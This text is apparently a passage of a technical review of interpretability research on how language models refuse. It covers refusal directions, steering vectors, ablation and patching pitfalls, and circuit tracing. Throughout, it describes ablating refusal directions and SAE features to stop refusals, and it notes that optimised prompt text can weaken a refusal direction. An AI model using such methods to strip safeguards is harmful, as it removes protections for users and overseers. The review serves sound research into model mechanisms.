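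These figures are well above most of Joad and colleagues' cosines between safety and non-safety refusals, and they don't depend on a shared harmless pool. The paper adds that each shift has a component of 0.92–0.95 along a common direction and a remainder of 0.32–0.39. This is the same finding in another form. If the common direction lies halfway between two unit vectors with cosine $c$, the two parts always have lengths

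$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}} \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}$$

and putting in 0.70 and 0.79 gives the reported ranges. Even two shifts at right angles would each have a component of 0.71 along the common direction.

The matched prompts raise a more serious doubt. In the example, both edits replace a private or fictional person with an institution. The instructions for writing the answerable prompts encouraged this by recommending public institutions for both reasons. The common direction may therefore represent the difference between a person and an institution as well as refusal.

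A probe trained to separate refused from answered safety prompts was 80–86% accurate on the knowledge prompts, but a probe trained on the knowledge prompts was only 58–63% accurate on the safety prompts, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers suggest that safety refusals rely more on the shared component. The knowledge probe may also have learned to recognise made-up names, which would help it on its own prompts but not on real neighbours.

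The paper calls its account "commit-then-specify", meaning that a shared component commits the model to refusing and the last layers specify the grounds. The logit lens supports the second step. In the final layer of the further-trained Llama, the common direction favours words such as "sorry" and "regret", and the difference between the two shifts separates words such as "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy". But the late layers may only put into words a distinction the model made earlier, because to refuse at all, it must already have detected either that the novel is unknown or that the neighbour's number is private.

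The researchers added each average shift to the models' states on prompts they normally answer. Both shifts raised refusals on both kinds of prompt, strongly in Llama, moderately in Qwen and only slightly in Gemma. The leftover parts of the shifts changed the reason a model gives, as expected, but the researchers show this for only one matched pair of prompts. They note that the leftover parts need not correspond to independent causal mechanisms.

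### Where different routes meet

Two vectors that point in different directions can still act through the same components. Cheng and colleagues tested this with three refusal vectors, one computed from average states and two obtained by training. The cosine similarities between them were only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, they identified the connections in later layers that carried its effect. These sets of connections overlapped by about 90% or more in both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B.

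The connections identified for one vector also carried most of the effect of another, whereas a random set twice as large carried less than 10%. Setting 85–96% of each vector's coordinates to zero preserved most of its effect, and the vectors agreed on some of the coordinates that mattered. Two vectors can therefore have a low cosine similarity and still agree on coordinates that produce their effect. These results are good evidence that the three vectors share a path to the reply. They don't show that different reasons for refusing share a path, because all three vectors came from the same contrast between harmful and harmless prompts and entered at the same layer.

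*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* compares two reasons for refusing: harmful content and questions about the model itself, such as a request to reveal its system prompt. For each reason in turn, it ablates 250 associated SAE features at layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B.

| Features removed | Refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of questions about itself |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Harm features | 55% | 100% |
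| Self-reference features | 95% | 35% |

If each intervention mainly affects its own kind of refusal, the two kinds cannot depend entirely on the same features. However, the test used only 10–20 prompts of each kind, and the result for the self-reference features is weaker than it first appears. Removing those features mostly replaced formal refusals with evasive answers. Average compliance rose by only 0.2 on a five-point scale, an increase too small to distinguish from zero.

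The effects were less separate in the late layers. At layer 31 of 42, ablating harm features also made the model comply more with questions about itself, by 0.65 points, though the confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 1.35. The researchers favour an explanation with two distinct circuits, but they suggest that layer 31 encodes refusal language, which would fit a late stage shared by both kinds of refusal.

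In another test, the model kept refusing questions about itself when the harmfulness direction was added, but it gave different reasons. Words such as "harmful" and "illegal" became four times as common. Information about why to refuse can therefore affect how the model words its reply, even when that information doesn't come from the request.

### What would count against each reading

If a model still refuses questions it could answer after researchers remove a refusal mechanism, that mechanism can't explain all of its refusals. The models instructed to refuse everything come close to this case. They were able to compare fission with fusion, but mostly still refused after researchers ablated the direction for harmful requests. A single mechanism for every kind of refusal is therefore unlikely, though one mechanism could plausibly produce all refusals of harmful requests. Evidence against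 that would be two interventions that each stop refusals in one category, such as fraud or weapons, and leave the other intact. To count refusals in such a test, researchers would have to check what the model discloses as well as how it words its response.

If several refusal mechanisms share an output stage, we should see separate effects in early and middle layers and joint effects in late ones. The layer-31 result fits this, but it rests on very few prompts. If researchers traced ordinary refusals made for different reasons and found little overlap between the late components involved, this explanation would fail. If they found a large overlap, they would need a control, such as a sympathetic reply to bad news, because any two replies that begin with "I'm sorry" probably share some components. If the sympathetic reply used the same late components, those components would be producing apologies,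 not refusals in particular.

Wollschläger and colleagues' search may have created the refusal directions rather than discovered them. This concern applies less to difference-in-means vectors, which are computed from real hidden states. An optimised vector can change a reply by a route the model does not normally use, and random vectors are a weak control for a search that adjusts thousands of numbers. A better control would run the same search for an arbitrary behaviour, such as answering every request with a recipe. If that produced equally large cones, the refusal cones would be weak evidence about how the model refuses.

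Evidence against this reading would have to come from ordinary prompts. The component along each direction would need to vary naturally between requests and help predict which ones the model refuses, and swapping only that component between two requests would need to change the replies. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that adding optimised text to a prompt can weaken one of their independent directions, so the model's input can affect it, but ordinary requests do not contain such text.

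## If steering changes refusals, has the mechanism been identified?

Researchers have found many vectors that control refusals, including cones of optimised directions and 11 directions computed from different kinds of refusal. If several vectors have the same effect, we can't use that effect to determine which of them, if any, the model itself uses. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem. A quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine its value, apart from harmless ambiguities such as the length of a steering vector, since adding $2v$ at half strength is the same as adding $v$.

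In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that a steering vector can never be uniquely identified from its effects on a model's output. Their conclusion is largely right, but their proof covers less than they claim, and their experiments test the conclusion only weakly.

### Adding what the model ignores

The argument starts from the logits, the scores that a model gives to every token in its vocabulary before turning them into probabilities. The Jacobian $J$ is a matrix that records how much each logit changes when each number in a hidden state $h$ rises slightly. For a small steering strength $\alpha$,

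$$\text{logits}(h + \alpha v) \approx \text{logits}(h) + \alpha J v$$

If $v_0$ is any vector in the null space of $J$, then $J v_0 = 0$ and $J(v + v_0) = Jv$. To first order, $v + v_0$ therefore steers the model the same way $v$ does.

For example, let a hidden state have three numbers, of which only the first two affect the output:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 5)$ change the output by $(1, 0)$. But the cosine similarity between them is $1/\sqrt{26} \approx 0.20$, so someone comparing their directions would think they had little in common.

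This kind of ambiguity is fairly harmless. All the equivalent vectors share the part that affects the output, and removing the rest leaves a single shortest vector, here $(1, 0, 0)$. The main risk is interpreting the ignored part, for instance by taking the 5 as a clue to what the vector represents.

### One prompt or every prompt

Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent only if they have equal effects on every prompt and at every strength. But their proof uses the Jacobian of a single prompt, and the Jacobian changes with the prompt. If the output for a second prompt depended on the first and third numbers, $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 5)$ would have very different effects on that prompt. Only a vector in the null spaces of both prompts would be safe to add, and in this example no nonzero vector is in both.

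An appendix to the paper states that only the intersection of the null spaces counts, but its illustration assumes that the Jacobians for all prompts have the same 896-dimensional null space in a 4,096-dimensional space. Two unrelated 896-dimensional subspaces of that space would normally share only the zero vector, because their dimensions add up to less than 4,096. One model's Jacobians are related, since they come from the same weights, but how much their null spaces overlap has to be measured.

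It is also unclear whether even one prompt has a sizeable null space. Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 logits and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so its Jacobian has far more rows than columns and need not have a large null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that the effective rank is lower, meaning that many directions have only a tiny effect on the logits.

There is decent evidence that models work mostly in a small number of directions. In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) averaged the Jacobian from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B to its last layer over 1,000 prompts, and found that a few directions carry most of the effect. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) also concludes that models operate in very low-dimensional subspaces, using linear formulas that reproduce a model's output on a given input almost exactly. But Delafrooz Noroozi and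 colleagues warn that the remaining "quiet" directions need not form an exact null space or be irrelevant in every context. Averaging can also hide a strong effect, because a direction that raises a number by 1 on one prompt and lowers it by 1 on another has an average effect of zero.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the size of the null space from how much hidden states vary along each direction, but a direction with little variation can still affect the model's output. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) intervened on the low-variance bulk of the residual stream and found that generation depends on it at every step. Activations also vary little along Olmo 3's refusal direction, yet removing it can stop refusals.

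### What the experiments measured

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B on five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They did not test refusal. For each trait, they computed a difference-in-means vector from 50 pairs of prompts, added a random unit vector at right angles to it, and used the sum to steer the model on 100 new prompts. Classifiers then scored the replies for the trait.

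The researchers compared the scores using Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a value below 0.2 is negligible. The mean $d$ over ten random additions per trait was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. The researchers take this as evidence that $v$ and the altered vectors are equivalent.

The result depends on how long $v$ is, which the paper doesn't report. If $v$ has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by less than 6 degrees, and the cosine between the old and new vectors is

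$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{10^2 + 1^2}} \approx 0.995$$

So small a change would probably make little difference even in a model with no null space at all.

A fairer test in the paper used random vectors perpendicular to $v$ and of the same length. These shifted the logits by 54–105% as much as $v$ did, whereas a vector in the null space would not have shifted them at all. Random perpendicular vectors therefore affect the output even when the average trait score hardly changes.

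Small differences between two steered models can also mean that neither vector had much effect. Another version of the paper, which covers formality, politeness and humour, reports that random perpendicular vectors alone were 96–101% as effective as the extracted ones. The simpler explanation is that the scores stayed close to their unsteered values under both, since a random direction is unlikely to make text as formal as a vector built for that purpose. In that version, the scores under $v$ and under the altered vector were also predicted to correlate highly, but the correlations were only 0.02 to 0.41. Random variation in the replies may account for some of the shortfall.

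The same doubt applies to the paper's comparison of two ways to find a steering vector. For sentiment in Llama, the difference-in-means vector and one from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variation, had a cosine of −0.54, yet the resulting scores differed by only 0.19 on Cohen's measure. We would expect similar scores if both vectors had weak effects. Two vectors pointing in largely opposite directions could also have the same strong effect if their perpendicular parts made up for it. But the sign of a PCA direction is arbitrary, so a PCA vector that controlled sentiment would be as likely to lower it as to raise it, and the two methods gave similar scores for all five traits in both models.

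### One score, many vectors

Different steering vectors can have the same measured effect on refusal even without a null space. Studies of refusal usually reduce the output to one score, such as the probability of refusing. To first order, adding a steering vector $v$ with strength $\alpha$ changes this score by $\alpha\, g \cdot v$, where $g$ is the score's gradient, a vector of how sensitive the score is to each number in the hidden state. At a given strength, all vectors with the same dot product with $g$ therefore change the score by about the same amount.

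Let $g = (2, 1, 0)$. Then $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 2, 0)$ both raise the score by 2, but they are at right angles and may change the rest of the output quite differently. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, fixing the effect on one score leaves 4,095 dimensions free, and fixing it separately for each of 100 prompts still leaves at least 3,996.

This ambiguity is more serious than the first kind because vectors with equal scores can work through different computations. For example, the harmfulness and refusal directions both induce refusals, but only the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer when it was asked whether a cake could cause harm.

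*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared steering vectors built from seven types of prompt. All seven types had the desired effect on average, although the vectors often pointed in different directions. On individual inputs, the effects varied widely and were often the opposite of the desired one.

An informal experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model with 2,048 numbers in each hidden state, found about 800 vectors, all at right angles to one another, that made the model write computer code. The search began with one such vector. Each new vector had to be at right angles to all the earlier ones and produce similar hidden states eight layers later.

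People discussing the result proposed four explanations:

- The model may store a common feature such as code many times over, so that it can choose the copy that interferes least with whatever else it is representing.
- The vectors may be artificial inputs that the model never meets in ordinary use. They were much longer than the original (about 20, against 7) and stopped working when shortened to its length.
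- Each may represent a different token that often occurs in code, and producing that token leads the model to carry on in code.
- All of them may contain a small component of one true code direction.

We can check the last explanation with some geometry. If $u_1, \dots, u_n$ are unit vectors at right angles to one another and $d$ is the true direction, also of length one, then

$$(u_1 \cdot d)^2 + \dots + (u_n \cdot d)^2 \leq 1$$

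If 800 vectors share the same cosine with $d$, that cosine is at most $1/\sqrt{800} \approx 0.035$. A vector of length 20 would then have a component of at most 0.7 along $d$. The original vector, with length 7, would need a cosine of only 0.1 to match that component, so the numbers are consistent.

However, in 2,048 dimensions, about one random vector in twenty has a cosine above 0.035 with any given direction. At length 20, such a vector has a component above 0.7 along that direction. If that were enough to make the model write code, about one in twenty random vectors of this length should do so too, which would be easy to test. Looking for the steering vectors in the model's states while it writes code normally would help to separate the first explanation from the second.

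### Strong effects through unused pathways

Steering can also work through a part of the network that is normally inactive. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates this with a network of three hidden units. In a version with simple numbers, the first and third units copy the input $x$, the second is always zero, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, so the input reaches the output only through $h_3$.

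Suppose we run the network on $x = 1$ and patch in part of its state from a run on $x = 3$:

| Part of the state replaced | Resulting state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third unit | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| The component along $(0.71,\ 0.71,\ 0)$ | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |
| The second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |

Patching along the mixed direction in the third row has the same effect as patching the unit the network uses, although the two are at right angles. Patching along the mixed direction carries information from the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, into the second, which does but normally never varies. The last row shows that we can detect this by keeping only the part of the direction that can affect the output. The effect then disappears, because the network never puts any information there. Researchers disagree about whether this explains the cases reported in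 real language models.

Choosing the vector with the strongest effect doesn't solve the problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares patching a learned direction with patching the whole hidden state, which involves no training and transfers everything the network computed at that point. When Qwen2.5-0.5B classified film reviews as positive or negative, patching one learned direction in the final state moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole state.

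To first order, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole state. If the whole state moves the answer by $T$ and one direction moves it by $3T$, the rest must move it by $-2T$. The learned direction is strong because it leaves out the parts that move the answer the other way, so its strength doesn't show that it isolates the concept better. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of the whole state instead of making one answer as likely as possible, most of the excess disappeared. Directions trained in the usual way also had effects at places inside the network where patching the whole state had no significant effect.

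This is another reason to be more careful with refusal vectors found by gradient descent than with those computed from average states.

### What narrows the choice

Varied prompts help if researchers compare the replies to each prompt and not just the average refusal rate, because each additional prompt can rule out vectors that had the same effect on the earlier ones. Measuring more of the output than whether the model refuses also helps, as with the cake question.

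Testing at several layers can help too, but not in the way Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest. They argue that a vector which is invisible to the output at one layer will usually become visible when carried forward to the next. If $M$ is the Jacobian from layer $l$ to layer $l+1$, the chain rule gives

$$J_l\, v_0 = J_{l+1}\,(M v_0)$$

When the left side is zero, the right side is too, so the vector remains undetectable in the output however far we follow it. Adding the same vector at a different layer is a new test because a different Jacobian acts on it. Measuring the intermediate states is also a new test, since $M v_0$ may be far from zero even if none of it reaches the output.

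Sparsity can give a stronger guarantee. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) train a network on the differences between hidden states of paired texts. One pair describes a pretty pink round matte frame and an ugly grey round metallic one, so three concepts change while the shape and object stay the same. They prove that explaining each difference with as few concepts as possible recovers the concepts' vectors, except for their order and scale.

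The proof assumes that the model represents concepts linearly, that the changing concepts don't outnumber the dimensions, and that the pairs are varied enough. In particular, two concepts can't always change together. Harmfulness and refusal do always change together in a dataset limited to refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, so the dataset would also need harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Even then, the proof only guarantees which vector represents a concept, and the model might not use that vector to determine whether it refuses.

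To identify the mechanism, researchers need evidence that the model itself writes the direction during ordinary refusals and that later components read it. Cheng and colleagues studied how components read it by calculating what individual attention heads in Gemma 2 2B output when they receive a refusal vector. Their three vectors have low cosine similarity with one another, but one head turned all three into words such as "forbidden". When they applied the logit lens directly to the vectors, one of the three decoded to nothing meaningful. The similarities between the vectors may therefore be easier to find in the components that read them than in the vectors themselves.

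## Why can removing a component mislead about what it does?

Removing an attention head, feature or direction and checking whether the model still refuses can mislead about whether the model uses that component to refuse. Refusals may continue even though the component contributes to them, because another component does the same job. They may also stop when an irrelevant component is removed, because the removal disrupts later layers. Patching has a related problem, because it can change the reply through connections that are normally inactive.

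### When either of two parts is enough

Suppose two features feed a refusal signal. Feature A responds to violence in the request and B to law-breaking. In an OR gate, either feature is enough to turn the signal on, while an AND gate needs both. A request for help with an armed robbery activates both features, and a request for a cake recipe activates neither. We can remove features while the model processes the robbery request, or insert them while it processes the cake request.

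| Experiment | OR gate | AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery, remove A or B | Refuses | Answers |
| Robbery, remove both | Answers | Answers |
| Cake, insert A or B | Refuses | Answers |
| Cake, insert both | Refuses | Refuses |

Removing one feature at a time reveals both inputs to an AND gate, where both are needed, but neither input to an OR gate, where either is enough. Inserting one feature at a time reveals both inputs to the OR gate but neither input to the AND gate. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) therefore warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two experiments are not symmetric.

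*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects methods that search for a whole circuit. Most of these methods rely on removal and try to keep the circuit small, so they tend to keep one branch of an OR gate and discard the other. The resulting circuit can reproduce the model's behaviour and still omit half of the mechanism, and another run of the search may keep the other branch. Gradient-based estimates miss both branches, because a small change in A makes no difference while B is fully active. Chen and colleagues propose searching by both removal and insertion. Connections that only removal finds belong to AND gates, those that only insertion finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find have effects that add up.

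### Does anything take over?

In the OR gate, feature B was active all along, but other results suggest that some parts become active only after another is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one attention layer of a language model, another attention layer increased its effect on the answer. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, this increase made up for about 70% of the loss, so the removed layer still looked somewhat important.

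In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this "self-repair" for single attention heads on ordinary text, in several model families. A head's direct effect is the amount by which its own output raises the score of the correct next token. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes exceeded the direct effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

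Part of this repair needs no backup at all. Before a model converts its last hidden state into scores, it divides the state by a number $S$ proportional to the state's length. Removing a head usually shortens the state, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If no other component changes its output, the score changes by

$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

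where $S'$ is the new divisor. Take a score of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02. The change is $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$, less than half of the expected loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that components that seem to back up a removed component are often counterweights, which work against it all the time. Suppose a head adds 5 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 2, for a total of 3. Without the head, the neuron subtracts nothing, so the score falls from 3 to 0. Because this drop is smaller than the 5 the head added, someone who compares only the two totals may wrongly conclude that the neuron stepped in to help.

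Weakening the head gradually can separate the two explanations. A counterweight's contribution changes in proportion to the head's remaining strength, while a backup stays at its resting value until the loss passes some level. Ahmad and colleagues ran this test on four models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. The researchers varied the strength of these neurons and measured 81 later components. The contributions of 68 changed linearly with neuron strength, with a clear slope, and 52 of those components were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others fairly well. Backups may still exist elsewhere, because the study covers a single task and the researchers had picked components that write words about truth and falsity.

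### Refusal features that were inactive

Prakash and colleagues report what looks like a backup for refusal. Ablating certain sets of SAE features together stopped many refusals, so these features seemed critical. But 77 of the 110 features in Llama-3.1-8B and 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma-2-2B were inactive on the relevant prompts.

Leaving the inactive features out of the ablation made it work on fewer of the 861 harmful prompts, even though setting an inactive feature to zero should change nothing. The number fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma.

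Prakash and colleagues attribute this to backup features. They propose that ablating the active features causes some inactive ones to switch on and restore the refusal, unless those are ablated too. Two further results give this some support. Ablating an equal number of randomly chosen active features had almost no effect on refusals, so the number of ablated features doesn't explain the result. When the researchers raised the supposed backup features on harmless requests, Gemma described meditation as potentially harmful and, at higher settings, refused to discuss it, while Llama only produced garbled text containing the word "no".

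Another possible explanation is that such a heavy ablation puts the model into a state that no prompt would produce, and features activate only as a side effect. The positions where they activated fit this explanation fairly well. In Llama, 74% of the features activated on system tokens, and about 97% of those activated on the marker that opens the text. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the state at the first token contains nothing about the request, and a feature that activates there is not responding to harm. It could still push later tokens towards a refusal, but the same ablation would activate it whatever the user had asked.

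A simpler possibility is that some features are inactive on the prompt but active while the model writes its reply. If the ablation continued during the reply, removing those features would affect it directly, even if they weren't acting as backups.

Repeating the ablation on harmless requests would help show whether the newly active features are a backup or a side effect. A backup that responds to harm should stay inactive on these requests, whereas a side effect should still appear. Prakash and colleagues report how ablating random features affected the replies, but it would also help to know whether this activates the same silent features. If random ablations that move the hidden states as far as the original one also activate those features, the activity is probably a side effect.

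Gentler interventions would be a further check. Instead of setting the active features to zero, researchers could weaken them step by step or give them the values they have on a similar harmless request. A real backup should respond to these changes too. It should also be active, without any intervention, on harmful requests that the model refuses even though they barely activate the main features. Weakening features step by step could give misleading results, because an SAE feature stays at zero until its input passes a threshold. A counterweight that responds smoothly could therefore appear to turn on suddenly.

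### What to put in the gap

Removing a component means replacing its output, because later layers still need an input vector. Researchers commonly replace the output with zeros, its average over a dataset, or its value from another prompt.

Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on a harmful request and 4 on a closely matched harmless one. Ahmad and colleagues place every replacement value $v$ on a single scale:

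$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here $m = 5$ is the midpoint, and $\Delta = -2$ is the harmless value minus the harmful one. A dose of $\lambda = 1$ leaves the neuron unchanged, $\lambda = 0$ removes only the difference between the two requests, and $\lambda = -1$ gives the neuron its harmless value.

| Replacement | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 |
| Midpoint | 5 | 0 |
| Average over data with nine harmless requests for each harmful one | 4.2 | −0.8 |
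| Value from the harmless request | 4 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −5 |

Setting the first neuron to zero moves it three times as far from its original value of 6 as setting it to the harmless value of 4. Suppose a later neuron computes $\max(0,\ 3 - x)$, where $x$ is the first neuron's value. The later neuron is inactive for every $x$ between 4 and 6 but outputs 3 when $x$ is zero. If that output affects refusal, zero ablation will make the first neuron appear to have an effect that never occurs in ordinary use.

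*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls this kind of damage "spoofing" because it comes from feeding later layers a misleading value rather than from withholding information. The paper proposes searching for the constant that does the least damage and counting any extra damage from zeros, averages or random values as spoofing. In the experiments of *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), a reduced model had to keep more components to perform well when the researchers replaced the rest with zeros than with averages.

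Replacing a component's output with its average disturbs the model less than replacing it with zeros, but the average can still be a value the component never produces. If a component outputs $(1, 0)$ for harmful requests and $(0, 1)$ for harmless ones, its average over equal numbers of both is $(0.5,\ 0.5)$, which it outputs for neither. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument that zeros and averages both take a model too far from states it can actually reach.

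Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend replacing a component's output with its value from another prompt, partly because the choice of prompt lets researchers ask a precise question. Suppose the model is processing "How can I kill a person?" and we replace a component's output with its value from "How can I kill a Python process?". This tests only what differs between the two requests. A component that responds to the word "kill" will look irrelevant, even if the model needs it to refuse, because its output is about the same for both. Using a request about yoga instead would reveal that component, along with everything else that responds to the difference between killing and yoga.

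Replacing part of a model's state can produce an unnatural state even if the new values come from a real prompt. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. If natural states fill a circle of radius 1, then $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both lie on its edge, but combining the first number of $(1, 0)$ with the second number of $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which lies outside. The researchers found such departures in practice with difference-in-means vectors, SAE reconstructions and learned directions. The departures are harmless if later layers ignore them.

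### Routes the model does not use

Grant and colleagues also built a small network in which the departure does matter. It sorts states into classes A and B, and answers A if the sum of its three hidden units is positive. One of those units computes

$$\max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

and is zero for every natural state of either class. The difference between the class averages is $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ -0.5)$. Adding it to the B state $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ gives $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 1,\ -0.5)$. The unit now outputs 0.5 and the network answers A, although this unit never contributes to a natural A. For the other B state, $(0, 0, 1, 1)$, the same vector works through a unit that the network does use. Someone who looked only at the answers would count two equal successes. Refusal directions are also differences between averages, so the same thing could happen with them.

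The misleading direction in the three-unit network of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, is one case of a general construction with two parts:

$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\big(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}\big)$$

The disconnected part differs between the two prompts but cannot affect the output, while the dormant part could affect the output but has the same value on both prompts. If the prompts differ by $d$ along the disconnected part, patching along $v$ moves the state by $d/2$ along the dormant part. Patching either part alone would have no effect on the output.

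The researchers then looked for real cases in GPT-2 Small. The model is told that Mary and John went to a shop and that John gave something to someone, and it should name Mary as the recipient. Earlier work had traced how it does this and found no significant role for the MLP blocks. The researchers trained directions to make the model prefer the wrong name, then measured the percentage by which patching along them reduced its preference for the right one. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

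| What they patched | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| All neurons of one MLP block | −8% |
| A learned direction in that block | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| A learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

The direction in the MLP block loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, while the direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of its effect. MLP blocks have many disconnected directions. In this one, 3,072 neurons feed into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the block's output. The researchers argue that patching the residual stream is less prone to this problem, which is somewhat reassuring because most refusal directions come from there.

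### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and point out that a direction everyone accepts as genuine can fail the test. In the three-unit network, whose output is $2h_2 + h_3$, moving along $(0, -1, 2)$ changes nothing, since $2 \times (-1) + 2 = 0$. The genuine direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, is that of the third unit and partly overlaps with this one. Removing the overlap leaves $(0,\ 0.4,\ 0.2)$. Patching from an input of 3 into an input of 1 should give 3, but along the trimmed direction it gives only 1.4, which is 20% of the intended change.

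By the same calculation, the misleading direction $(0.71,\ 0.71,\ 0)$ keeps 40%, so the test ranks the two directions in the wrong order in this network. Rescaling the trimmed directions to length one doesn't help, because it makes them identical. The original paper accepts that the units' roles in its toy network are arbitrary, since rotating the hidden layer would swap them. It argues that GPT-2 allows no such rotation, because the rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

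Wu and colleagues also find the GPT-2 evidence weak. Patching the learned MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They add that measuring the reduction in preference can be misleading, because a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50% without changing the answer. The original paper argues that several components often contribute to the same task, so halving the preference is a large effect for one component. That seems reasonable, and the low rate of changed answers doesn't explain why patching one direction has an effect when patching the entire block has none.

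The reply is more convincing about a second experiment, on factual recall. Each direction in that experiment was trained on a single pair of facts, so it may have learned only to produce one particular answer. Both sides expect such directions to be common in MLP blocks. Wu and colleagues think their presence reflects how the network represents information.

Changing a direction can affect a behaviour through a dormant route. Grant and colleagues suggest that this matters if researchers claim that the model normally uses the direction, but not if they claim only that the direction can control the behaviour.

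In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) first planted hidden pathways, inactive on all the test prompts, in four models, including GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B. They then trained directions to switch a model's answer between "he" and "she". When the planted pathway drove neurons outside their normal range, 81–100% of the successful patches worked mainly through it, so optimisation can find such pathways if they exist. Checking that a patched state looks natural offers little protection, because on this task the states that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states than those that succeeded through the model's original mechanism. Because the pathways were planted, these results don't show how often this happens in unmodified models.

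Liu and Chen then tested unmodified models. They reran each successful patch while keeping later neurons within their range when the model normally gives the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. With standard patching methods, at most 0.8% of successes depended heavily on out-of-range activity. The exceptions came from Qwen2.5-7B, when they forced the search to avoid the most obvious directions. About 30% of its successes in choosing between "is" and "are" relied on such activity in that case.

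These results suggest that dormant routes are rare in ordinary patching, but the check mainly detects routes that push neurons out of range. In tests with planted pathways, it caught 80–94% of the successes that did this, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. Ablating hundreds of SAE features could easily produce such combinations, because zero is a normal value for each feature on its own.

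## Can a refusal be traced step by step from prompt to reply?

Ablating or patching one part of a model doesn't show the whole pathway, or circuit, from the request to the first word of the reply. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced one such circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Others have looked for refusal circuits in open models. Their results agree in outline but not on the individual parts.

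### How an attribution graph works

The method comes from a companion paper. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, start by building a replacement model, in which a network called a cross-layer transcoder stands in for the MLP blocks. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a hidden state, whereas a transcoder learns to reproduce what an MLP block outputs. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

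$$a^{(k)} = f\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(k)} x^{(k)}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{(l)} = \sum_{k \leq l} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to l}\, a^{(k)}$$

Here $a^{(k)}$ holds the feature activations at layer $k$, $f$ sets any value below a threshold to zero, and $\hat{y}^{(l)}$ approximates the output of the MLP block at layer $l$. For Haiku, the researchers trained 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token.

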